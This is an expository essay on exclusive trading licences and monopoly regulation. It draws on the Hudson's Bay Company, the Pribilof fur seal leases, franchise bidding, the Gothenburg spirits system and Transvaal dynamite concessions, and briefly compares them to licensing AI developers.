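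Hunters could have chosen to limit how many beaver they killed even when prices rose, but Carlos and Lewis think the hunters' rules about land made this less likely. In much of the region, outsiders could not take furs for trade from another group's territory, but anyone in need could hunt there for food, including beaver. This protected people against starvation in a place where hunting often failed, but it also meant that a family that spared its beaver could not be sure of finding them later.

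Farther west, some Indigenous families had stronger rights and used them to conserve. Georgiana Ball's *The Monopoly System of Wildlife Management* (1985) reports that Carrier families in what is now British Columbia owned particular beaver streams. George Simpson, who ran the Hudson's Bay Company's North American operations, passed through in 1828 and thought the population was large enough to have destroyed the beaver if the hunting grounds had been open to all. Instead, each family took only what it needed and treated trespass as an act of war, sometimes punishing it with death. A decade earlier, another trader, Daniel Harmon, had complained that Iroquois trappers who came to the area without ties to any stream killed young and old animals alike.

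The Carrier families had the kind of control that the sole-owner argument requires, whereas the company had an exclusive right to buy. At Churchill, it protected beaver only by paying hunters less than a rival would have paid, so if it did conserve the population, the hunters bore much of the cost.

### Rivalry, merger and a new licence

Britain had conquered New France by 1763, and Scottish merchants in Montreal took over the French trade. From 1779, several of them combined in the North West Company. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *History of the North West Company* puts the company's share of the Canadian fur trade at more than two-thirds by 1795. Its leaders asked Britain to abolish the Hudson's Bay Company's monopoly in 1790–91. When that failed, they kept trading without permission.

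The Hudson's Bay Company began building inland posts in 1774. Its rivalry with the North West Company turned violent after Napoleon closed European markets to British goods, which brought on a financial crisis at the Hudson's Bay Company in 1809 and 1810. The company then pushed into its rival's territory and backed a farming colony at Red River, near modern Winnipeg, across the routes that carried the rival's food. In 1816, a fight at Seven Oaks, near the colony, killed 21 of the company's people and one man from the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, many of whom worked with the North West Company. Three years later, an armed Hudson's Bay force seized seven North West partners on the Saskatchewan River.

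The British government wanted peace and pressed the two companies to merge, which they did in 1821. That year, Parliament passed *An Act for regulating the fur trade*, which let the Crown grant exclusive trading rights over British territory beyond the settled provinces. The combined firm kept the Hudson's Bay name, and its monopoly now reached the Pacific. According to the University of Oxford, it had 173 posts across 7.8 million square kilometres.

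The licence required the company to help bring employees accused of crimes before the courts. The company also had to submit rules for reducing, and eventually ending, the sale of spirits to Indigenous people, and to promote what the government called their moral and religious improvement. The Crown attached similar conditions when it granted the licence again in 1838. These conditions did not include conserving beaver, so the company's treatment of them after 1821 shows fairly well what a monopolist would do without a quota.

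### Conservation in one region, destruction in another

Years of competition had left beaver scarce, and Simpson set out to rebuild the stock. Harvey Feit's *Myths of the Ecological Whitemen* (2007) describes his measures. Simpson told traders to discourage hunters from killing beaver in their first year, usually by paying less for small pelts or refusing them. He told them to do the same with summer pelts, which were thinner and worth less. A beaver family that survived intact into autumn could also repair its dam and store food, which helped the young survive the winter. He tried to restrict steel traps and set quotas on purchases in the most depleted districts.

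The success of these measures depended on the hunters. A trader could refuse a small pelt, but only a hunter could avoid catching the animal, for instance by placing traps away from the lodge, where the youngest beaver seldom went. Feit makes this point against the anthropologist Shepard Krech, who had argued that northern Indigenous peoples learned conservation mainly from Europeans. The company's traders were less reliable. A post manager who obeyed a quota had less profit to report, and many applied the limits only occasionally. The policies were not generally judged a success until the second half of the century.

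Where rivals were still trading, the company dropped the limits on purchases, because trappers would have sold the surplus to someone else. In some areas it even supplied equipment to help strip the country of fur, expecting smaller competitors to run out of money before the animals returned.

It did this most deliberately in the Snake River country, south of the Columbia River. American trappers were moving in, and Britain and the United States had not yet settled who owned the region. In an 1824 journal entry quoted by the conservation group Martinez Beavers, Simpson described the area as a rich preserve of beaver that "for political reasons we should endeavor to destroy as fast as possible". According to a University of Washington account, he wanted a "fur desert" to keep Americans away from the company's better trapping grounds farther north. The plan worked, and the beaver population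 collapsed.

This contrast is more telling than the one between the eighteenth-century posts, because the same governor ran both policies in the same years. He conserved the animals where he expected the company to benefit and destroyed them where he did not. The monopoly itself gave him a motive for destruction, since a fur desert was useful only to a company with a secure and valuable interior to protect.

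### Liquor, prices and the Sayer trial

During the rivalry with the North West Company, spirits had been an easy way to win customers. In a letter of May 1822, published as *Alcohol & the Fur Trade*, Simpson declined to discuss alcohol from a moral point of view. According to *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)*, a history of the fur trade in western Canada, the alcohol trade shrank after the rivalry ended, as did violence and intimidation.

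Some later testimony from the company itself supports this. *Head to Rogers*, a letter the company sent to the Colonial Office in April 1866, reports that traders from British Columbia had brought spirits to the Peace River and Athabasca districts. The company's local governor wrote that the Beaver people there had long been unable to get liquor, though the North West Company used to sell it to them. The company had a commercial reason to complain about these newcomers, but his account fits the pattern elsewhere, in which rivals brought liquor and a secure monopolist had less need of it.

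The monopoly hurt Indigenous and Métis trappers in other ways. Simpson closed dozens of posts, and across most of the territory trappers could trade their furs only with the company. Some historians think this made them pay too much for goods. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* adds that the company paid in credit instead of cash, so trappers had to spend their earnings at the post that bought their furs. The company began paying cash only in the late nineteenth century, when railways brought competitors closer. A century earlier, hunters at York Factory had played the English and French off against each other and turned away goods they did not like.

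The company could not seal its southern border. OpenTextBC's *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* explains that American whisky traders filled the gap in the market left by the new limits on liquor. Métis traders at Red River began taking furs across the border to Pembina, in United States territory. The duty to sell less liquor therefore helped weaken the monopoly that was supposed to carry it out.

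In 1849 the company prosecuted four Métis men for trading furs without its permission. Pierre Guillaume Sayer, a former employee, was tried first. The jury found him guilty under the charter of 1670, but an armed crowd had gathered outside the courthouse, and the judge let him go without a sentence. The company dropped the other three cases. In London that year, James Edward Fitzgerald's *An Examination of the Charter and Proceedings of the Hudson's Bay Company* disputed whether the exclusive right had ever been valid. The legal question no longer mattered much at Red River, because people there now knew that the company could win in court and still be unable to stop anyone from trading. It remained the largest business in the region but faced growing competition after 1850.

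### Fur seals on land and at sea

The Pribilof leases gave the licensee a much better starting position. Fur seals gather to breed on a few small islands, where the Treasury's agents could watch the hunt and enforce the quota. The ban on killing females also made biological sense. One bull mates with dozens of females, so hunters can take many young males without reducing the next year's births.

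The Alaska Commercial Company killed close to its limit of 100,000 seals in most years of the first lease. Nobody knew how many the herd could lose each year without shrinking. In the early 1870s Henry Wood Elliott, a naturalist working for the Treasury, measured the breeding grounds, assumed how much space each seal took up, and estimated that there were more than four million. Later naturalists thought there had been nearer two or three million.

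However, the seals live at sea for most of the year, and the lease gave the company no rights there. In the 1880s growing numbers of schooners, many of them from British Columbia, followed the herd along the coast and into the Bering Sea. Their crews could not easily tell males from females in the water, and most of the seals they killed were female. A nursing mother killed on a feeding trip left a pup to starve on the islands, and she was usually pregnant with another. Many of the seals they shot also sank before the crews could recover them.

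Starting in 1886, the United States seized several Canadian ships, claiming the right to protect the seals throughout the eastern Bering Sea. Britain objected that the ships had been on the open ocean. The North American Commercial Company began the second lease in 1890. It was allowed to take 60,000 seals in its first season but took only about 21,000. Elliott returned that summer, found the herd much smaller, and blamed hunting both on land and at sea.

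The two governments sent the dispute to a tribunal in Paris, which ruled in August 1893 that the United States had no right to protect or own seals beyond the three-mile limit. The lease could therefore exclude people from the islands but not from the ocean, much as a national licence for AI could not bind a developer abroad. The tribunal also banned American and British ships from hunting seals within 60 miles of the islands at any time, and in a large part of the North Pacific from May to July.

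The rules did not save the herd. Nursing females often feed more than 60 miles from the islands, and many were still doing so in August, which the closed season did not cover. In 1894, the first year under the rules, ships took about 62,000 seals from the herd, while the hunt on the islands took about 16,000. Japan had not taken part in the arbitration, so its ships could legally hunt as close as three miles from shore. The United States banned its own citizens from sealing at sea in 1897, but this left more seals for other hunters.

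The government gave up revenue by limiting the kill on land, but it didn't get the benefit because schooners could kill the spared seals the following spring. Under the terms that the Supreme Court upheld, the company owed about $77,000 for the 7,500 seals taken in 1893. A full catch of 100,000 would have brought the government just over $1 million.

An official count in 1912 found about 216,000 seals. Killing at sea was probably the main cause of the decline, because it removed breeding females. But the first lessee also kept filling a quota that Congress had set without a reliable count, and there is little sign that it wanted to take fewer seals than the law allowed.

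### What it took to keep outsiders out

The United States, Britain, Japan and Russia ended the hunt at sea with a treaty signed in Washington on 7 July 1911. It banned their citizens from killing fur seals at sea in the North Pacific north of the 30th parallel. Indigenous people on the coast could still hunt from canoes without firearms. Each country also agreed to keep out skins taken illegally at sea, so crews that broke the ban would struggle to sell their catch.

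The treaty gave the countries that stopped sealing a reason to want a larger herd. The United States agreed to give Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins taken annually on the Pribilofs. If the islands yielded 20,000 skins, for instance, each country would receive 3,000 without sending out a ship. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, which it would recover from their later shares. Russia and Japan made similar promises about the seals on their own islands.

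In both trades, restraint lasted only where someone could keep outsiders away from the animals. At Churchill, distance may have kept them away for the company. Carrier families used weapons, and protecting the seal herd took an agreement among four governments and a permanent share of the catch. An exclusive licence did not keep outsiders away in any of these cases, because either it did not bind the most troublesome competitors or the licensor could not punish them.

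Keeping other sealers away did not necessarily require a private licensee either. Congress ended the leasing system in 1910, the year before the treaty, and government employees took over the hunt. A 1912 law then stopped commercial killing on the islands for five years. Official estimates of the herd passed one million around 1930, twenty years after the last company left.

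## What a licence can require and whether capping profit helps

The Treasury agents on the Pribilofs could enforce the sealing company's quota by counting skins, but most duties that protect the public are harder to check. A licence can require an explosives maker to train its workers properly, but the firm and the inspector may disagree about what proper training is, and a judge may know less about it than either. Some economists have hoped that auctioning the licence would partly replace competition in the market. Swedish towns instead capped what the owners of the firm licensed to sell spirits could earn.

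### Competing for the licence

Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace the idea of an auction to the English reformer Edwin Chadwick, who in 1859 proposed inviting contractors to bid for whole services, such as gas, railways and London's water. He guessed that a contractor would supply every house with clean spring water for little more than twopence a week.

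Harold Demsetz gave the idea its modern form in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). He argued that several firms can bid for a licence even if only one will serve the market. If the licence goes to the firm that promises the lowest price, bidders will undercut one another until the winner expects only a normal return. Demsetz was responding to economists' usual argument that a government must set the prices of a natural monopoly.

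If the ferry owners in the earlier example had bid for the licence by offering lower fares, the winner should have ended up with about £40,000 a year instead of £100,000, and the monopoly rent would have disappeared.

Low prices are the wrong goal for a product that harms outsiders. In the earlier example, giving the licence to the firm that offers the lowest price would cut the price from £60 to £20 and double sales from 40 units to 80, which would undo the lower sales that made a monopoly attractive. The government can instead give the licence to the firm that offers to pay the most for it. The winner would still charge £60 and sell 40 units, because a fixed payment doesn't change which price earns the most, but the government would collect the monopoly rent.

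When the winner pays also affects how careful it will be. Suppose the ferry owner pays the town £748,000 at the start, which is what twenty years of rent at £60,000 a year are worth. It then loses £60,000 a year if the town revokes the licence. If it instead pays the town £60,000 every year, it keeps only a normal return, and losing the licence costs it almost nothing. Annual payments therefore remove the charter value that was supposed to make a licensee cautious, but few firms may be rich enough to bid if they must pay in advance.

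### Williamson's reply

Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg each replied to Demsetz in 1976. Williamson complained that economists treated regulation with contempt without asking where markets would do better. His argument against franchise bidding, as Crocker and Masten describe it, follows a contract from the first auction to its renewal.

The first problem is choosing the firm. A lowest-price auction works well if the buyer cares only about price, but most public services also have to be reliable and of decent quality. The lowest bidder may be the most efficient firm, or it may plan to provide a worse service or ask for more money later.

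The winning firm then has to build things that are worth little anywhere else, such as pipes under one town's streets. It will not do so on a one-year contract, because the government could demand a lower price once the pipes were in the ground. The firm could also demand a higher price, since no other firm has pipes there. A long contract protects both sides from this problem, which economists call hold-up: using a partner's lack of alternatives to demand better terms after the partner has committed.

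Over fifteen or thirty years, however, costs, technology and the public's needs change in ways that nobody can predict. A long contract is therefore incomplete, meaning that it cannot specify what the parties must do in every case. The parties can add procedures for adjusting prices, auditing accounts and settling disputes. But a government that does all this is regulating the firm, and the auction was supposed to make regulation unnecessary.

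When the contract ends, the incumbent has the equipment, the trained staff and the best information about costs. A rival would have to buy the equipment at a price the incumbent will dispute, or build its own. The second auction may therefore be much less competitive than the first.

Williamson illustrated the argument with Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids to install and run a cable television system, and promised the franchise to whoever offered the lowest monthly fee for basic service. It left the price of the second tier of channels and yearly changes in the basic fee to be agreed later. The fifteen-year contract set damages for delay and let the city cancel if the company was late.

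The simple test encouraged misleading bids, and Oakland made a poor choice. The city then quarrelled with the company over price, quality and the construction timetable. It had the right to acquire the company's equipment and transfer it to another operator, but was unable or unwilling to exercise that right. In Williamson's view, the city could then only regulate the company or put up with a monopoly.

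### How well bidding worked elsewhere

Williamson admitted that Oakland might not be typical. Crocker and Masten review several larger studies of American cable franchises. Robin Prager looked at 92 Massachusetts communities between 1973 and 1981 and found that most franchises had attracted adequate competition, and that the winners had not systematically broken their promises. Mark Zupan found that cable rates were lower where more firms had bid, and that cities had raised rates by demanding extras, such as free connections for public buildings.

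Prager's later survey of 221 communities across the country was less reassuring. More than a fifth reported problems such as serious disputes, construction delays or mediocre service. Communities that had awarded their franchise without competition were, if anything, more satisfied. But cities may have skipped the auction when they already trusted a company, so this is weak evidence that auctions made things worse.

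The renewal figures fit Williamson's argument best. Of 3,516 American communities, only seven did not renew with the existing company. This could mean that cities were trapped, or that most were content. Zupan compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises and found clear differences in only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay service. He suggested that companies behaved because they cared about their reputations and cities had some power to punish them.

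Crocker and Masten object that these studies show how bidding performed, but not whether regulation would have done better in the same towns. Almost every American city used franchises for cable, so there were few regulated cities to compare them with. Earlier franchises provide some evidence. Through most of the nineteenth century, American cities bought gas, water and streetcar services under franchises of twenty to fifty years. George Priest found that cities first wrote increasingly detailed contracts, then gave up and left prices and standards to council subcommittees or arbitrators. By the time states set up regulatory commissions in the early twentieth century, many cities were already regulating these services in practice.

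Some long contracts have gone well. London Underground put out to tender a thirty-year contract to run, maintain and renew its electricity network, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* reports that the problems of Oakland did not arise. But London Underground was a single expert buyer with good reason to notice power cuts, which put it in a much stronger position than the neighbours of a powder store.

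*Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* cites a later argument of Williamson's that a franchise holder will skimp on maintenance if nobody can see what condition its equipment is in. Cable customers notice a bad picture the same evening, but neglected safety equipment can go unnoticed for years. A firm that neglects it can also afford to bid lowest.

### What the owner decides when the contract is silent

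*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents a formal model of when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private firm to do so. If contracts were complete, meaning they specified what to do in every situation, the choice wouldn't matter, because the government could write the same instructions for either. Since contracts are incomplete, the answer depends on who has residual control rights, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A private firm licensed to run a facility for a fixed number of years has these rights until the licence expires.

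Suppose the manager of a licensed explosives factory can save £10 million by replacing experienced night staff with new recruits. The licence requires "adequate" staffing, and the recruits meet that standard. But the change also raises the risk of an explosion, and that added risk costs the neighbours the equivalent of £25 million. A private owner gains £10 million and loses nothing, so it makes the change, and society as a whole loses £15 million. If the government owns the factory, the manager needs its permission, and an honest official who understands the danger will refuse.

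The basic model rules out a case this extreme, since it assumes that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves, but the same reasoning applies. It also suggests that if the government noticed the plan in time, the two sides could gain £15 million by agreeing to keep the experienced staff. If they split that gain equally, as the model assumes, the government would pay the firm £17.5 million: £10 million for the saving it gives up and £7.5 million as its share of the gain. The firm would then have a reason to look for more dangerous savings that it could offer not to make.

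In the full model, a manager can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality in ways the contract does not cover, and on improving quality. A private owner keeps all the money it saves but gets only half the value of an improvement, because it has to persuade the government to pay for it and they split the gain. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change, so he has to take account of the damage from cost-cutting. But he gets at most half the net value of either change, and less if the government can replace him and still use his ideas.

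An example shows how these incentives can balance. Suppose spending e on the search for savings cuts costs by 20√e and does unwritten damage worth e, while spending i on improvements adds quality worth 20√i. A private owner chooses e to maximise 20√e − e, which gives e = 100. Society would also subtract the damage and maximise 20√e − 2e, which gives e = 25. The table applies the same method to the other choices, with all amounts in thousands of pounds.

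| Who decides | Spent on savings | Costs saved | Unwritten damage | Spent on improvements | Value of improvements | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 25 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Private owner | 100 | 200 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Public manager, hard to replace | 11 | 67 | 11 | 25 | 100 | 119 |
| Public manager, half of whose ideas can be used without him | 4 | 40 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 76 |

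The private owner always has the lowest costs, but with these figures it does four times as much damage as the ideal planner. A public manager who is hard to replace does much better, but one who is easier to replace makes so little effort that public ownership loses almost all its advantage. Hart and colleagues therefore favour public ownership if cost-cutting does serious damage that a contract cannot prevent, and if improvements either matter little or would happen just as readily under public management.

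American private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper than public ones, mostly because they paid guards less. A government study in Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The state nevertheless judged all three to be very good and warned that the prisons might have recorded incidents differently.

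A detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, shows how an auction can make the problem worse. ESMOR won the contract from the immigration service by bidding well below a rival, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract described the kind of guards ESMOR should hire, but the company was still able to recruit people who had guarded goods in warehouses. It also gave them less training than the contract required, and the immigration service failed to enforce that term. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

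The samples are small, and the riot involved a breach of contract as well as a gap in one. The evidence still supports the model's narrower point that contracts are weakest on matters such as the use of force and staff quality, where safety often depends on judgement.

### What this means for dangerous activities

A licence works best for duties that an outsider can count or measure, such as a limit on the number of seals killed or a minimum distance between a powder store and the nearest house. It works less well for training, maintenance and workers' willingness to report mistakes. Hart and colleagues think private firms can safely make most weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon should perform and test it before paying. They think it would be unsafe to give a firm control of nuclear weapons, because the firm could threaten to withhold them in an emergency unless the government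 paid it a huge sum. A general could make the same threat, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. With a firm, it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late.

A government can license a firm to operate machinery but keep the decisions that nobody can specify in advance, such as whether to shut down in a crisis. It then needs officials who understand the machinery, but a shortage of such officials may be why it licensed a private firm.

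Competition can also encourage a firm to maintain quality that its contract doesn't specify, if customers can judge that quality and switch to another supplier. This does little for most hazards, because an exclusive licence leaves customers no other supplier, and the people at risk, such as those living near a factory, may not be customers.

Public ownership has weaknesses that the basic model leaves out. Officials may use a public firm to reward supporters with jobs, which raises its costs. But Hart and colleagues argue that corruption can also lead to too much privatisation. A company will pay a large bribe for a long and profitable contract, but a public manager whom the government can dismiss at any time has little reason to buy his post.

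### With no second firm to compare

A regulator who does not know what a service should cost can get some idea by comparing several firms that provide it. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed paying each regulated monopoly a price based on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. He noted that Medicare, the American health programme for older people, did something similar when it began paying hospitals a set amount for each type of case.

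Suppose five towns each have one water company, and a regulator pays every company the average cost of the other four, so no company can raise its own price by wasting money. All five start with costs of £100 per household. If one cuts its costs to £90, the regulator still pays it £100, and it keeps the difference. The other four now receive £97.50, so they lose money until they cut their costs too. Once all five have costs of £90, the regulator pays each of them £90.

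A regulator with one licensee can look only at that firm's past. If it sets this year's price equal to last year's cost, a firm that cuts its costs from £100 to £90 keeps the saving for a year and then must accept a lower price. The firm may do better by staying inefficient, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that the prospect of a future entrant can solve this problem in theory if the regulator can offer a long contract that the two sides will not later want to renegotiate, but not if it can offer only short contracts.

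Even with several firms, comparing costs can make a hazardous trade more dangerous. If the first company saved its £10 by neglecting safety, it would look efficient, and the four careful companies would lose £2.50 per household for doing their work properly. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, found that yardstick competition may also discourage investments that would make a firm efficient.

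The regulator could compare firms' safety records, but disasters are too rare for this to be very informative. If five firms each have a 2% chance of a disaster every year, there is about a 36% chance that none of them will have one in ten years. Near misses and surprise inspections are more informative, and a second firm gives the regulator something to compare them with. If a sole licensee reports forty leaks a year, the regulator can't easily tell whether its safety is poor or its reporting is unusually honest.

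A country can still make some comparisons between firms if it licenses one in each region instead of one for the whole country. Swedish towns arrived at this arrangement by accident.

### The Gothenburg system

In nineteenth-century Sweden, a town could sell its spirits licences to the highest bidders. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, an official handbook from the early 1900s, explains that where towns still did this, the governor had to judge the bidder "fit and proper". It concedes that selling to the highest bidder looked hazardous for temperance. The person who expected to sell the most drink could afford to bid the most.

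The mining town of Falun tried limiting private profit from spirits in 1850, and Gothenburg developed the system from 1865. Under this system, a town gave its spirits licences to a single company, or *bolag*, whose shareholders could earn only ordinary interest on their capital. The rest of the profit went to public purposes. Managers received no share of the profit on spirits, so nobody in the company gained by persuading customers to drink more.

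Gothenburg capped shareholders' returns at 6% a year. An older account reprinted in *The Gothenburg licensing system part one* (2018) gives the company's paid-up capital as £5,700, so shareholders could receive at most £342 a year, while the town received an average of £30,000. The shareholders' limit was about a hundredth of the profit, and once they reached it they had no financial reason to care whether the company sold more spirits or fewer. Nobody could hold shares without the directors' permission.

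The cap removed the temptation to push sales, but it also weakened other incentives. The firm that owned the explosives factory would have no reason to make a dangerous £10 million saving if the whole saving went to the town. For the same reason, it would gain nothing by looking for a safer process. It would also have little charter value to lose, since its shareholders could earn similar interest elsewhere. A capped firm's behaviour depends heavily on the character of its managers and on whoever receives the surplus. The section on licensing a single developer discusses the corporate forms some AI companies have adopted, which are also supposed to restrain the profit motive.

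### Whether people drank less

The Swedish companies made spirits harder to buy. According to *Sweden’s alcohol policy*, a history by the vodka producer The Absolut Company, the new rules set a minimum age of 18, banned sales on credit and required staff to turn out drunk customers. Stockholm set up its own non-profit company in 1877, and 106 of the city's 193 pubs closed that year. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* reports that the number of retail and permanent public-house licences in Swedish towns fell from 216 per 100,000 people in 1870 to 80 in 1900. By then, 87 of the country's 92 towns had adopted the system.

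According to the same handbook, spirits consumption per person had fallen over the previous twenty years by about 40% in Stockholm and 45% in Gothenburg. Admirers abroad reported a similar drop, from about 29 litres a year to about 16, and claimed that convictions for drunkenness had fallen even faster.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Both cities already had a company when the twenty years began, so the figures show a decline under the system, not what changed when a company replaced private sellers. Hardly any towns without the system remained for comparison. The temperance movement was also growing, and may have reduced drinking whoever owned the bars. Convictions depend on how strictly the police enforce the law as well as on how much people drink.

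The companies did not control all alcohol. *Gothenburg City*, a hostile account from the time, called it a delusion that the company controlled the city's liquor trade. Even *Public Control*, an early twentieth-century reply to critics of the similar Norwegian companies, quotes Jørgen Irgens of Bergen, who wrote in 1902 that none of them had a monopoly of beer or wine. A person who switched from spirits to beer would count as a success in the figures, even if he drank as much alcohol as before.

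The fall in the number of licences is the most solid result, because it follows directly from what the companies did. Fewer bars, no credit and no pressure to sell probably reduced drinking somewhat, but how much of the 40% or 45% they explain is unknown.

### Towns that needed the money

Gothenburg originally planned to spend its share of the profit on improving the lives of the working classes. In 1868, three years after the system began, the town insisted on using the money to reduce local taxes. From then on, every local taxpayer had a small financial interest in the sale of spirits.

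In the earlier example of a harmful product, each unit does £60 of harm. A town that receives the profit gets £1,600 a year if its company sells 40 units, but only £1,200 if it sells 20, the best quantity for society. Because the better outcome would reduce the town's income by £400 a year, a council that looks only at its budget will run the company as a private monopolist would.

Towns also paid some of the costs of drunkenness, such as policing and poor relief, so they had more reason for restraint than a private owner. But the national rules gave them a direct financial reason to adopt the system, because a town could keep a larger part of its licence fees and company profits if it set up a company. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* acknowledges that this partly explains why so many towns did so. Fees and company profits across the country came to about 12.4 million kronor, and towns,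 counties and rural districts argued a good deal over how to divide them.

Critics concluded that the system had given local government a financial stake in drinking. It is hard to say how often this changed a decision. Towns did close many bars, which a council interested only in money might not have done. But a single well-run bar can bring in as much as several competing ones, so towns could sometimes close bars without losing revenue.

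South Carolina borrowed the idea in 1893 but put the state in charge. *Sober by Act of Parliament* describes how the state replaced its saloons with dispensaries that sold liquor only in bottles, to drink elsewhere. This removed private profit from retail sales, but officials still chose which distillers to buy from, and accusations of bribery helped end the state system in 1907. Many other people can still gain from the trade when the seller's profit is capped or abolished.

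### From town companies to a state monopoly

By 1914 the Swedish system's own supporters could see its flaws. The handbook *Sweden*, published that year, lists the lack of any central control and of standard prices. Dozens of companies did the same job under similar rules, which was ideal for judging each company against the others, but there was no central body to make the comparisons. Customers could also buy spirits from a company or dealer in another town.

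Reformers responded by controlling the buyer as well as the seller. The doctor Ivan Bratt developed a system in Stockholm in which the company recorded each customer's purchases and limited how much he could buy. A 1914 change in the law let the government grant a company with such a system its own control area, into which outside dealers could not bring spirits. Sweden soon extended individual rationing to the whole country. The companies could now choose who bought spirits, and customers carried a ration book, with the amount they could buy depending on their sex, income and social position. Voters narrowly rejected full prohibition in a 1922 referendum.

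In 1955 Sweden abolished the ration book and merged the local companies into one state-owned retailer, Systembolaget. Profits from retail sales now went to the national treasury, which also collected the alcohol taxes. The state stopped limiting what each adult could buy and relied more on price, the number of shops and persuasion. *The role of the state in consumer culture* describes one result, a campaign called Operation Vin that ran from 1957 to 1985. Systembolaget used marketing, which the Gothenburg reformers had wanted to remove from the spirits trade, to move Swedes from spirits to wine. It presented wine as the healthier choice.

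## Firms that hold the licence but depend on outside suppliers

An exclusive licence keeps other sellers out of a trade, but it does not give the licensee everything it needs to operate. The Hudson's Bay Company, for example, relied on Indigenous hunters for its beaver. A licensee in a technical trade may rely on a single maker of a chemical, a fuel or a machine. That supplier can take most of the monopoly rent or halt the trade, even though it holds no licence that the government could revoke and may be in another country.

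### Two monopolists in a row

In the earlier example of a harmful product, buyers take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q pounds, and each unit costs £20 to make. A sole licensee sells 40 units at £60 each and makes a profit of £1,600. Now suppose the £20 is the cost of an input that only one outside company can make. The licensee needs one input for each unit it sells and has no other costs.

If the supplier charges £w per input, the licensee earns (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when it buys Q = (100 − w)/2 inputs. The supplier can predict this, so it sets w to maximise its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The best price is £60, halfway between 20 and 100. The licensee then buys only 20 inputs and sells the product at £80.

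| | Licensee makes its own input | Licensee buys from a sole supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the input | £20 (its cost) | £60 |
| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Price to the public | £60 | £80 |
| Supplier's profit | none | £800 |
| Licensee's profit | £1,600 | £400 |
| Joint profit | £1,600 | £1,200 |

The supplier takes two thirds of the joint profit. The total is smaller than before because of double marginalisation, in which each firm adds its own mark-up without counting the sales the other firm loses as a result.

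For a harmful product, the fall in sales may be welcome. If each unit does £60 of harm, 20 units is the best quantity for society. If the harm is only £10 a unit, the best quantity is 70, and the loss to society rises from £450 with one monopolist to £1,250 with two. In this example, adding the second monopolist makes society better off only when the harm exceeds £50 a unit.

The supplier also weakens the other arguments for an exclusive licence. A licensee that earns £400 instead of £1,600 has a quarter as much to lose if the government revokes its licence, so it has less reason to be careful. The supplier's £800 is hardly at risk, because any replacement licensee would have to buy from the same company.

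An auction also helps less. If the government gives the licence to the firm that will pay most for it, no bidder will offer more than £400. If it chooses the firm that promises the lowest price to the public, bidders will resell the input for what they paid. The supplier then faces the public's demand directly, and its most profitable price is still £60. The public pays as much as it would to a single monopolist, and the supplier keeps the whole £1,600.

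The two firms can avoid the second mark-up by merging, or by agreeing that the supplier will sell the input at its cost of £20 and charge a fixed yearly fee. Under that contract, the licensee would go back to selling 40 units at £60, and any fee between £800 and £1,200 would leave both firms at least as well off as before. A government that wanted lower sales would then have to cap them itself.

### When the supplier raises its price later

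In that example, the licensee knows the price of the input before it spends anything. A supplier has more power once the licensee has built something that works only with that supplier's product. This is the hold-up problem, which the previous section described between a city and its cable company.

Suppose a licensee expects to sell £3 million of explosives a year for five years, and a supplier offers to provide the chemicals for £2 million a year. Ignoring interest, a £3 million factory looks worthwhile, because it would earn £5 million over the five years after the cost of chemicals. Once the factory is built, the supplier raises its price to £2.9 million a year. The licensee is still better off running the factory than closing it, but over five years it recovers only £500,000 of its £3 million.

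A duty to supply the public weakens the licensee's bargaining position with its suppliers. If the firm would lose a valuable licence by stopping work, it may pay more than £3 million for a year's chemicals and run at a loss until it can find another supplier.

Kynoch, a British explosives company, faced a form of this problem in South Africa. According to Norton (1948), it had agreed selling prices with the mines on the assumption that glycerine, a main ingredient of dynamite, would cost between £45 and £50 a ton. When Kynoch tried to buy glycerine on long contracts in early 1908, its competitors, English soap makers and Nobel's company in Glasgow, combined to buy up the supply, and the price to Kynoch rose to £72. Norton was writing forty years later, but his account shows the danger of agreeing fixed selling prices when the cost of ingredients can still rise.

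One defence is for the firm to make the input itself. Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate, built his own explosives works in the Cape after the Nobel Dynamite Trust refused to lower its prices, according to Engineering News' *Modderfontein museum preserving dynamite history*. This works for a very large buyer, but a small licensee may find that building its own factory costs more than paying the supplier's mark-up.

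### Dynamite in the Transvaal

The South African Republic, or Transvaal, was a Boer state that became one of the world's main gold producers after prospectors found the Witwatersrand reef in 1886. Its miners needed huge amounts of explosive to blast gold out of hard rock. President Paul Kruger's government wanted an explosives factory inside the country so that it would not depend on foreign suppliers.

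The Transvaal had tried this once before. According to a British MP's question printed in Hansard in May 1899, the Transvaal's parliament, the Volksraad, granted the sole right to make explosives in 1882, but the London company formed to use that right never made it profitable and closed in 1888.

In 1887 the government gave a new monopoly to Eduard Lippert, a merchant's son from Hamburg. According to the Financial Mail (2021), the grant ran for sixteen years and required him to build a factory within a year. He could import raw materials free of duty, but not dynamite itself.

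Lippert passed the concession to a company owned largely by French shareholders. A newspaper account from about 1899, *History of Dynamite Monopoly*, explains that this company imported explosives instead of making them. The Transvaal meanwhile refused import permits to Nobel, which had dominated the market. Britain complained that this broke an 1884 treaty protecting foreign trade, and the Transvaal cancelled the concession in 1892.

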